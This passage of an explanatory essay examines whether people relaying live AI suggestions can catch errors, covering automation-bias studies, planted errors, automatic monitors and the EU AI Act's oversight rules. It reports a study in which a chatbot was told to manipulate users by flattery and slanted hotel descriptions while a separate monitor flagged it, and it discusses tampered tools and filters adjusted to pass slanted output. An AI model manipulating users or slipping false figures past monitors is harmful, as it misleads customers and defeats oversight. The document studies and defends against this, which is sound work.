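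The wearers therefore took only 1.6 seconds longer to answer with a whisper than without one, and hearing a whisper takes about 0.7 seconds. They probably did little checking in the time that remained. The researchers did not plant any wrong whispers, so the study can't show how many the wearers would have repeated.

The researchers also measured quality in a way that did not reward checking. Human and AI raters put each cue in one of five categories, the highest being "highly relevant/immediately used". A cue that the wearer used later scored one point less, and a relevant cue that the wearer did not act on scored two points less. A false cue could therefore get the top score if the wearer repeated it at once. Chen and colleagues chose the final version of their system partly by this score. A developer who did the same for a commercial product might favour cues that people repeat without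 thinking.

ChatAR's cues are longer, but the wearer may say them, change them or ignore them. In a second experiment, the same 16 students each had two two-minute conversations with the experimenter, who wore the headset both times but saw cues in only one. The students rated the conversation with cues livelier (5.8 against 5.1 on a seven-point scale) and about equally smooth. One student complained that the subject had suddenly changed. The experimenter had brought up newly displayed information, so a cue had changed the topic even though the experimenter was free to ignore it. However, an experimenter demonstrating a system has more reason to use its cues than most people would.

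Fujimoto also designed the moving text to hide that the wearer was reading. With the moving text, partners thought the wearer was reading 29% of the time, compared with 51% with the fixed window. The design makes eye contact more natural, but it removes a sign that might have made partners more cautious.

Agents have to think more to build a sentence around a short cue than to read a script aloud. An agent who hears "fifty pounds" has to know what the money is for, so a cue about the wrong subject should be hard to use. The agent also chooses the wording, which leaves the tool, or anyone who has tampered with it, less room to flatter or persuade.

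But an agent can fit a false figure into their own sentence as easily as a true one, and people can reword a suggestion without checking it, as some physicians did when they edited AI-drafted messages. A short cue can also make a false figure harder to catch because it gives no reasons. For example, an agent who knows that a contract ends in June has grounds to doubt the script "The exit fee is £50 because your contract ends in March", but not the cue "£50".

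### Answering before the AI does

People can judge a suggestion better if they already have an answer of their own. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) had people look at photographs of meals and pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave the right answer three-quarters of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw them only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

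When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. Facing one of the three obstacles raised this to 27%, still well below the 49% for people without AI. The effects of the three obstacles did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first over simply waiting.

The obstacles also made the system seem more complex, and they did not raise accuracy across all questions, including those the AI got right. Participants who trusted the AI more, or wanted to use it more often, did worse when it was wrong. An employer who chooses a design by asking staff which they like could therefore pick one that makes errors harder to catch.

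Seeing the AI's answer can also undo the benefit of answering first. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues asked 150 people in Spain to rate the probability that defendants were guilty as high, medium or low. Each participant read witness statements in three cases, and in the last case the AI's assessment contradicted the statements. Of the 74 people who judged this case before seeing the assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it.

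The first group then saw the AI's assessment and had to confirm or change it. Only 43% of their final answers were right, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34% when that group confirmed or changed it. Only 10 of the 74 ended up agreeing with the AI, but another 32 chose "medium", so seeing the assessment had made many people less sure of a correct answer without persuading them to agree with it.

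Software could record the speaker's first answer and prompt them to pause or ask a colleague if the tool's answer differs. For example, an agent might enter the fee they expect and see a warning if the tool gives a different figure. This would help with both noticing and judging, but only if the agent usually knows the fee. Chen and colleagues' participants answered fewer than two in five questions correctly on their own, so most of their disagreements with a good tool would have come from their own mistakes.

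Time pressure makes it more important that people answer before seeing the AI's advice, but also makes this less practical. In a second experiment with 316 people, Swaroop and colleagues found that those under time pressure relied too much on the AI, especially when they saw its advice before answering. They were also quickest when they saw the advice first, which gives a busy call centre a reason to show it first.

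Judging independently is also tedious when there is a lot to check. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), 12 experienced graders had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's marks for 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves, and found this inefficient and frustrating. They later suggested focusing on cases where they expected the AI to do worse, such as answers with no marks or full marks. A live assist could ask for the speaker's own answer only when the suggestion contains a price or a dose.

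### Source material and second listeners

If the screen shows the relevant line of the price list beside the suggestion, the agent can compare the two instead of having to remember the fee. This mainly helps the agent judge whether the suggestion is correct. The line has to come from the price list itself, because a summary by the same tool could repeat the mistake. The agent also may not have time to read it.

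People may follow the AI even with the evidence in front of them. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people classified pictures of fictitious tissue by whether they contained more dark cells or more light ones. An AI label appeared directly above each picture, and it was always wrong for samples in which 60% of the cells were dark. In the third experiment, people without the AI misclassified 4% of these samples. Those who saw its labels misclassified about a third, although they could see from the picture that the label was wrong.

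A second person could do the looking and listening. Simultaneous interpreters usually work in pairs and take turns, and the one resting may write down names and figures for the one speaking. The resting interpreter can help with both noticing and judging because they don't have to speak while they listen.

If a speaker catches 30% of errors and a second listener catches 60% of the rest, together they would catch 72%. The true figure would probably be lower, because the errors a speaker misses are likely to be the plausible ones, which the listener would find harder to catch too. Two people who rely on the same screen may also make the same mistake. Even air traffic controllers left 38% of wrong readbacks uncorrected.

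The listener also needs a way to reach the speaker in time. If a note arrives after the speaker has given the wrong fee, the speaker can still correct it, which protects the customer if they haven't yet acted on the figure. A full-time second listener nearly doubles the cost of staffing a call. One listener could cover several calls, but would have to divide their attention.

### Warnings and planted errors

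Warnings are much easier to add. Vicente and Matute tested several in three experiments with the tissue samples. In the first, they told some of 175 students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and gave the rest no figure. In the second, about half of 198 participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. In the third, they repeated that warning with 243 people, about a third of whom worked without AI.

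| Warning | Errors with warning | Errors without warning | Errors without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "20% are wrong" (first experiment) | 13% | 29% | not tested |
| "80% are correct" (first experiment) | 20% | 29% | not tested |
| General warning (second experiment) | 17% | 30% | not tested |
| General warning (third experiment) | 32% | 35% | 4% |

These figures cover only the samples that the AI labelled wrongly. The general warning cut errors by almost half in the second experiment but made no significant difference in the third. Emphasising the error rate looks more effective than emphasising accuracy, though the difference between those two groups was not significant.

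In the third experiment, more than 80% of the people who used the AI said they had noticed it make mistakes, and on average they put its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. Knowing how often a tool is wrong evidently doesn't enable people to reject a particular wrong answer. The warning did have one lasting benefit. After the researchers switched the AI off, warned participants no longer made significantly more errors than people who had never used it, while unwarned participants still did.

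More specific warnings may work better, as the telephone experiment with a change of voice suggested, but an employer can warn only about faults it already knows of.

Another way to keep people alert comes from airport baggage screening, where software adds images of weapons to some X-rays of passengers' bags and then shows screeners whether they spotted them. This makes targets less rare and gives screeners prompt feedback. Feedback combined with payment helped Shaw and Nave's participants. Planting errors in AI output would also give employers a detection rate for their own staff.

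Suppose one in 1,000 of a tool's suggestions is wrong, and the employer plants an error in one of every 100. Agents would then see about 11 errors in every 1,000 suggestions instead of one. If people miss errors because they are rare, agents would probably object more readily, though to sound suggestions as well as wrong ones.

Live conversation makes the method harder to use. A screener who misses a planted image of a weapon endangers nobody, because there is no weapon in the bag, but an agent who misses a planted fee may give it to a real customer. In a text chat, the software can block the planted message when the agent tries to send it. It cannot block what an agent has already said aloud, so for spoken conversations an employer would need to use practice calls or plant harmless errors. Harmless errors are often easy to spot, and agents on a practice call know that somebody is testing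 them. Either method could therefore overstate how many serious errors they would catch at work. Agents who learned to recognise planted prices might also be no better at noticing slanted advice.

### Automatic screening

Software can also check a suggestion before it reaches the speaker. It can compare a fee with the price list in a fraction of a second and, unlike the speaker, doesn't have to listen to a caller at the same time. It can then alert the speaker to a doubtful suggestion or withhold it.

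*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested alerts in typed chats with 150 people. Participants planned a trip and prepared a presentation with a chatbot instructed to be manipulative in 10 of its 28 messages, for instance by flattering the user or describing one hotel much more warmly than another. A separate AI model read each message. When it detected manipulation, a cartoon dog barked and a note named the suspected tactic.

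People who could dismiss the note followed 54% of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 72% for people without the monitor. Only 13% of them chose a hotel that was more expensive and rated worse than the alternative, compared with half of the people without the monitor. Participants who had to write a reply to each alert followed 63%, and those who had only read a briefing about the tactics beforehand followed about 60%. Neither result differed significantly from having no protection, though 30 people per group may have been too few to detect a modest benefit.

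Participants could also flag messages as manipulative, but 80% never flagged any of the scripted manipulations. The alerts did not lead people to flag more. The monitor detected manipulation for them, and in many cases its note was enough to change what they chose.

Among people who could dismiss its notes, the monitor missed an average of 1.3 of the 10 manipulative messages and wrongly flagged about 4 of the other 18. About two-thirds of its alerts were right, but only because so many of the messages were manipulative. If 10 of a tool's 1,000 suggestions were bad, a monitor with the same error rates would catch about 9 of them and also flag about 220 good ones. Only one alert in 27 would be right, and the Copenhagen dispatchers disregarded some correct alerts even when nearly one in five was right. A newer model, or a program that only compared prices, could do much better.

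Withholding doubtful suggestions avoids alerts, but the speaker then sees only what the filter has let through. Suppose the filter removes 87% of errors, roughly as the monitor did. The remaining errors are rarer and may be harder to recognise. If the speaker used to catch 50% of errors and now catches only 20% of those that remain, the filter and the speaker together still stop about 90%. This protects customers much better, so an employer has good reason to install the filter even if it makes staff less vigilant.

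However, the filter stops 87 of those 90 errors in every 100, and the speaker stops about three. Most of the review has moved to the software and to the people who choose what it checks, set its threshold and read the log of what it withheld. These people can look things up without keeping a caller waiting. But if one company runs both the tool and the filter, someone there who deliberately slants the suggestions may be able to adjust the filter to let them through. Poonsiriwong and colleagues kept their monitor separate from the chatbot partly so that an outside party without the chatbot provider's incentives could run such a monitor.

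## Whether a live human check counts as oversight

An employer can install a filter, add a second listener and still describe the speaker as the person who oversees the AI. Whether that description is accurate depends on what a person needs in order to oversee anything. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) derive four conditions from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. Kevin Baum is a co-author, so the conditions come from the same school as the distinction between gates and switches.

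### Four conditions for effective oversight

The person must have causal power, meaning they can change what the system does or its effects. A broken stop button gives only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, as does a workplace that ignores objections. A real but unattractive option still counts.

The person must also have epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to reduce the risk. They need to understand what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how they can intervene and what would happen if they did.

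Self-control means the person can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Exhaustion or a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander can take this away. A reflex can be enough, as when someone hits a stop button milliseconds before a robot injures a worker.

Finally, the person must have fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other interests. An overseer who doesn't care about errors, or has a reason to let them through, fails this condition no matter how much they know.

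Sterz and colleagues treat all four conditions as necessary, and say each can be met to varying degrees. They leave open how much of each is enough, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool require different amounts. They also say that their account is better for judging whether oversight is effective than whether something is oversight at all. Gaube and colleagues' requirement that somebody must explicitly assign the role is more useful for deciding whether something is oversight.

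### Repeating a script word by word

A person who repeats what they hear through an earpiece word by word has some causal power, because they can fall silent, though this is awkward on a call. But Sterz and colleagues point out that people may lose their causal power if they have only a split second to override an output, and a close shadower has about a quarter of a second for each word. The shadowers in Corti's chatbot experiments had even less power, because the rules required them to say whatever they heard.

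Their epistemic access is worse, since they begin before hearing the end of the sentence and can't look anything up.

Self-control is also in doubt. Speakers often begin to say a wrong word even after detecting it internally, so a person may decide to stop and still fail to. Intentions can conflict too. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who has to hire the best candidates while guarding against unfair AI rankings, and may find that one duty interferes with the other. Someone whose job is to keep a customer talking has a similar conflict, since every stop interrupts the conversation.

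Such a speaker may meet the conditions for catching garbled words and obvious absurdities. They usually don't meet them for plausible false statements, because they don't know enough to recognize the error, even if they want to do well.

### Choosing among written replies

An agent who picks a written reply from a screen is in a much better position. They can read the whole reply before the customer sees any of it, and can edit it or write their own. If the software offered three replies with the same wrong fee and no empty box to type in, the agent could choose one but not correct the fee.

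Alibaba's agents had these options, yet they hardly distinguished matching suggestions from mismatched ones, and they decided so quickly that many probably didn't look at the customer's records. Sterz and colleagues define epistemic access as knowledge the person has, so an agent who never opens the price list lacks epistemic access even if the employer has put the list one click away.

Intentions may also fall short of what the role requires. An agent whose pay depends on the number of chats loses money by checking. That agent may want customers to get correct answers, but not enough to open the records 200 times a day.

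### Interpreting with the original in one ear

An interpreter who can hear the speaker has an independent source to compare with the caption on screen. They can say what they heard and ignore the caption, as professional practice requires. This is the best of the three arrangements in terms of the interpreter's power and intentions.

An interpreter's access to what the speaker said varies from moment to moment. They know enough to reject "15 million" only if they clearly heard "fifty million" and still remember the sound. Even being well placed to catch an error doesn't guarantee an accurate translation, since the professionals in Chmiel's experiment translated only a quarter of the conflicting items accurately.

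The two explanations for that result correspond to different conditions. An automatic preference for printed text would be a lack of self-control. A habit of trusting scripts would be a lack of epistemic access, because the interpreters misjudged how reliable the text was.

An interpreter can therefore oversee only the parts of the on-screen text that they have heard and still remember. An organisation that says its interpreters check the captions should limit the claim to those parts.

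### What Article 14 requires

The best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The text as of July 2026, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

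As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to interrupt the system. Another article requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

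Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in this list. The powers to disregard output and interrupt the system match causal power and self-control, and the requirements on understanding match epistemic access. The list has little that directly matches fitting intentions. It also leaves out the system's input, which can matter as much as its output. If speech recognition turns "fifteen" into "fifty" and the tool then gives a sensible answer about fifty, an agent who sees only the answer cannot trace the mistake.

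Article 14 does not set a detection rate. Its most demanding check applies to remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. Deployers may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. No similar rule requires a second listener for spoken advice.

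The AI Act's reference to automation bias is the first mention of a cognitive bias in EU law that Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) know of. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, they report finding no explanation in the Act's history for why lawmakers named only this bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier also see a mismatch in who has to deal with automation bias. The provider must make awareness of it possible, but the bias occurs at the deployer's workplace. Their preprint notes that its causes include motivation and the organisation of work as well as software design. A provider can put a warning on an agent's screen but can't reduce the number of calls the agent has to take.

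Enforcement would also be difficult. To prove that automation bias distorted a decision, a regulator needs to know what an unbiased person would have decided. That is easy to establish for an exit fee with a published price, but much harder for an agent's judgment about whether to mention a cheaper tariff. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that technical standards refer to current research on the bias, and that the law hold both providers and deployers accountable. They also ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself, and not just awareness of it.

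Vicente and Matute's experiments support that last suggestion, because their participants knew the AI made mistakes and still followed many of its wrong labels. A company could comply by making its staff aware of automation bias and still find that they catch few additional mistakes.

### Whether the Act reaches live assists

Most live assists probably fall outside Article 14. The Act's list of high-risk uses has a section on essential services, reprinted in Statewatch's *Annex I*, that covers eligibility for public benefits, creditworthiness, the pricing of life and health insurance, and the handling of emergency calls. A tool that suggests answers about electricity tariffs matches none of these.

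In May 2026 the European Commission published its interpretation of the list, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission's *Essential Services* summarises the examples, which include a high-risk tool that listens to emergency calls and helps the call-taker recognise life-threatening conditions. This suggests that the Copenhagen software would be high-risk too. A tool that only transcribes the call and picks out keywords is not high-risk, although a wrong transcript could also mislead a call-taker.

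The guidelines also treat a chatbot as high-risk if it answers an official's legal questions about whether a particular person qualifies for benefits. The official makes the decision, but the chatbot's answers materially influence it.

*When does AI become “high-risk”?*, a guide from the business association BRCC, draws the general conclusion that companies can't avoid the high-risk classification just by keeping a human formally involved. How they make decisions in practice also matters.

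One of the Commission's exemptions is in tension with this. It concerns a tool that transcribes a conversation between an official and a benefits applicant, then writes a summary that will inform the decision. The tool is not classified as high-risk insofar as the official was present and can check the summary. The possibility of a human check therefore helps exempt the tool from the rules that would require effective oversight. The official heard the whole conversation and so is better placed than a live speaker to check the output, but could still miss an omission in the summary.

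The high-risk rules don't apply yet because EU lawmakers postponed them through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment is dated 8 July 2026, was published on 24 July and entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The rules will apply to the listed uses, including emergency calls, from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. They will apply to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

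### Human review of machine translation in US healthcare

A United States rule deals more directly with machine translation. The Department of Health and Human Services issued it in 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, and it took effect that July. Hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health funding must have a qualified human translator review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

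The rule defines machine translation as text-based, so it fits a consent form or a discharge letter better than a spoken conversation, but its standard for reviewers is still useful. A qualified translator has to be proficient in both languages, which rules out a nurse who reads a translation app's sentence aloud in a language they don't speak. That nurse only passes on the app's output, while a translator with both texts can compare them and correct the translation before a patient relies on it.

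### A worked example with invented rates

Since these laws set no detection rate, an organisation could follow them without knowing how many errors its staff stop. A calculation with invented figures shows how few that might be. Suppose a tool gives an agent 200 suggestions in a shift, two of which are bad. The agent notices half of the bad suggestions, judges 60% of those to be wrong and stops 70% of those in time:

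0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21

An average shift includes two bad suggestions and 198 sound ones. The agent stops 21% of the bad suggestions, so about 1.6 get through. If the agent also stops 2% of the sound ones, that adds about four needless stops, and only about one stop in ten is right.

The table varies these figures. With a very short lag, the agent stops only 20% of the suggestions they have judged wrong. An agent who reads each suggestion before speaking notices 60% of the bad ones, judges 70% of those to be wrong and, of these, stops 95% in time. In both cases, the agent wrongly doubts sound suggestions as often as before, but the lag changes how many of those doubts lead to a stop.

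| Invented case | Bad suggestions in 200 | Bad ones stopped | Bad ones let through | Needless stops | Share of stops that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 2 | 0.42 | 1.58 | 4.0 | 10% |
| Very short lag | 2 | 0.12 | 1.88 | 1.1 | 10% |
| Reading before speaking | 2 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 5.4 | 13% |
| Tool wrong 10% of the time | 20 | 4.20 | 15.80 | 3.6 | 54% |
| Tool wrong 0.1% of the time | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 4.0 | 1% |

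More time nearly doubles the number of bad suggestions the agent stops, but most stops are still needless. The tool's error rate affects the share of needless stops much more than time does. With a tool that is wrong once in 1,000 suggestions, the agent would make a correct stop about once in 24 shifts and a needless one about four times a shift. A supervisor who saw only the interruptions might well tell the agent to stop less often.

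The check can still be useful despite its low precision. If each needless stop takes ten seconds, the starting figures work out to about a minute and a half lost for each bad suggestion stopped. That may be acceptable if the errors are serious.

The average can also hide large differences between kinds of error. An agent who stops 40% of garbled suggestions and 2% of suggestions that misstate a fee would stop 21% overall if the two were equally common. Someone who wanted to inject a false statement, such as a wrong fee, would be stopped only 2% of the time.

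### The case against relying on human review

Figures like these support the argument that people can't provide as much safety as review requirements imply. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green concludes that most research contradicts the assumption behind these policies, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong.

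Human reviewers can trust an algorithm too much or too little. Police in London greatly overestimated how often a facial recognition system's matches were right. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, usually in ways that Green considers harmful. Explanations of an algorithm's output don't reliably help, and can make people trust wrong recommendations more.

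Green's second objection is that the policies make faulty algorithms easier to adopt, because officials can point to the human as protection. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer-generated risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score has no use if it may not change any sentence, and that if it does change sentences, it needs to be good enough to do so.

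Users who lack an answer of their own can seldom check one from a live assist, as Chen's earpiece experiment suggested. Employers would therefore have trouble defending a similar pair of claims about the tool, that it supplies answers its users don't have and that the users check those answers.

Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that human review is incoherent for many policing tasks that use general-purpose AI. With an older, narrow system, an officer might receive a risk score and weigh it against other information. A general-purpose model can write the whole analysis, and to find an error in it, the reviewer has to know the right analysis already or work it out. A reviewer who already knows it gains nothing from the tool, and one who works it out repeats the work the tool was meant to save.

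The argument is strong for long summaries and assessments, but it leaves out cases where checking is much easier than producing. A person who can't recall a name may recognise it at once. An agent can compare a fee with a price list faster than they could write a sentence about it. If a suggestion saves ten seconds and checking it takes five, half of the saving remains. For short factual suggestions, review is therefore a trade-off between speed and safety, though a live conversation may not allow even five seconds for a check.

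Relins and Birks also doubt that organisations can reserve careful review for "high-stakes" uses. A routine incident summary becomes important when a supervisor uses it to decide whether somebody needs protection. A call about an electricity tariff could become important in the same way if the customer mentioned a breathing machine at home. The AI Act classifies the tool by its intended use, so its categories wouldn't reflect that change.

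### What people add

Defenders of human review can point to cases where it worked. Green acknowledges one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Sterz and colleagues cite the same research and warn against dismissing human oversight before anyone has defined it clearly. The experiments on distorted questions suggest that people catch most errors that are far enough from the truth.

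People also know things about a situation that a tool may not. An agent who hears a caller crying won't read out a cheerful offer, even if it is accurate. A fixed rule could hardly foresee all such cases. But discretion can also introduce unfairness. Green cites evidence that judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. An employer who lets agents depart from suggestions would need to look at which customers benefit.

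Green's evidence also applies only partly to live assists. Much of it concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, and nobody knows the answer when the judge decides. But somebody could catch many of a live assist's errors by looking up the answer. The main obstacle to catching those errors is lack of time, which an employer can do more about.

### Responsibility and blame

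A third defence is that a person, unlike a tool, can answer for what they say. A customer who receives a wrong figure can complain about a named agent, and an agent who expects to have to explain their conduct may pay closer attention.

Sterz and colleagues hold, however, that a person is morally responsible only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. These are three of the four conditions for effective oversight, and naming someone as responsible doesn't give them any they lack. An agent who had no way of knowing that a fee was wrong isn't morally responsible for the error in this sense, though the employer who arranged the work may be. Legal responsibility can follow different rules.

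People's own sense of responsibility seems to follow a similar pattern. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Compared with participants who had a meaningful choice, those without one felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This shows how overseers see their own part, but other people may still blame them.

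Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that operators often take the blame for systems over which they had little control. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for such an operator. The name refers to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the driver, though a blamed operator protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Green agrees the investigators could have been more thorough. But the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time, and department leaders had chosen to use it.

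Blame doesn't always fall on the person who voices an error. After KTVU broadcast false names for the pilots, it reportedly dismissed three producers, who had had more time to check than the anchor. Still, people who voice AI output are unusually exposed to blame. A recording of the call captures the agent saying the false words, while the AI's suggestion may exist only in the tool's log. If the employer doesn't keep that log, the agent can't show where the words came from.

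Accountability measures meant to strengthen a human check can also weaken it. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who have to file a report whenever they override a system may stop overriding it. Agents can also blame the tool for a mistake if they repeated its suggestion, but not if they departed from it. If managers punish mistakes made by departing from the tool more than mistakes made by following it, agents have a reason to repeat whatever they hear.

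In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) see a similar problem with software that carries out tasks for its users. Developers ask users to review its actions but give them few of the means to do so. After many requests for approval, users stop paying close attention. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to design for the overseer's needs, and employers to train staff and rotate them before they tire.

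Gaube and colleagues also warn against making people responsible for harm they cannot prevent. They divide oversight into layers, so an organisation can assign parts of it to people with more time. One person may correct individual outputs as they appear, while others study many outputs together and change the system, or check that it meets legal requirements. An agent on a call could help with the first task by stopping obvious errors. Staff who compare logs with the price list could find the false fees that agents repeat.

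Green would go further and require a government agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works. The agency could not start until the public had reviewed and approved the plan. Public approval suits an emergency service better than an electricity supplier, but a private company could also be required to show evidence, for instance from practice calls with planted errors, before it tells customers that a person checks what the AI suggests.
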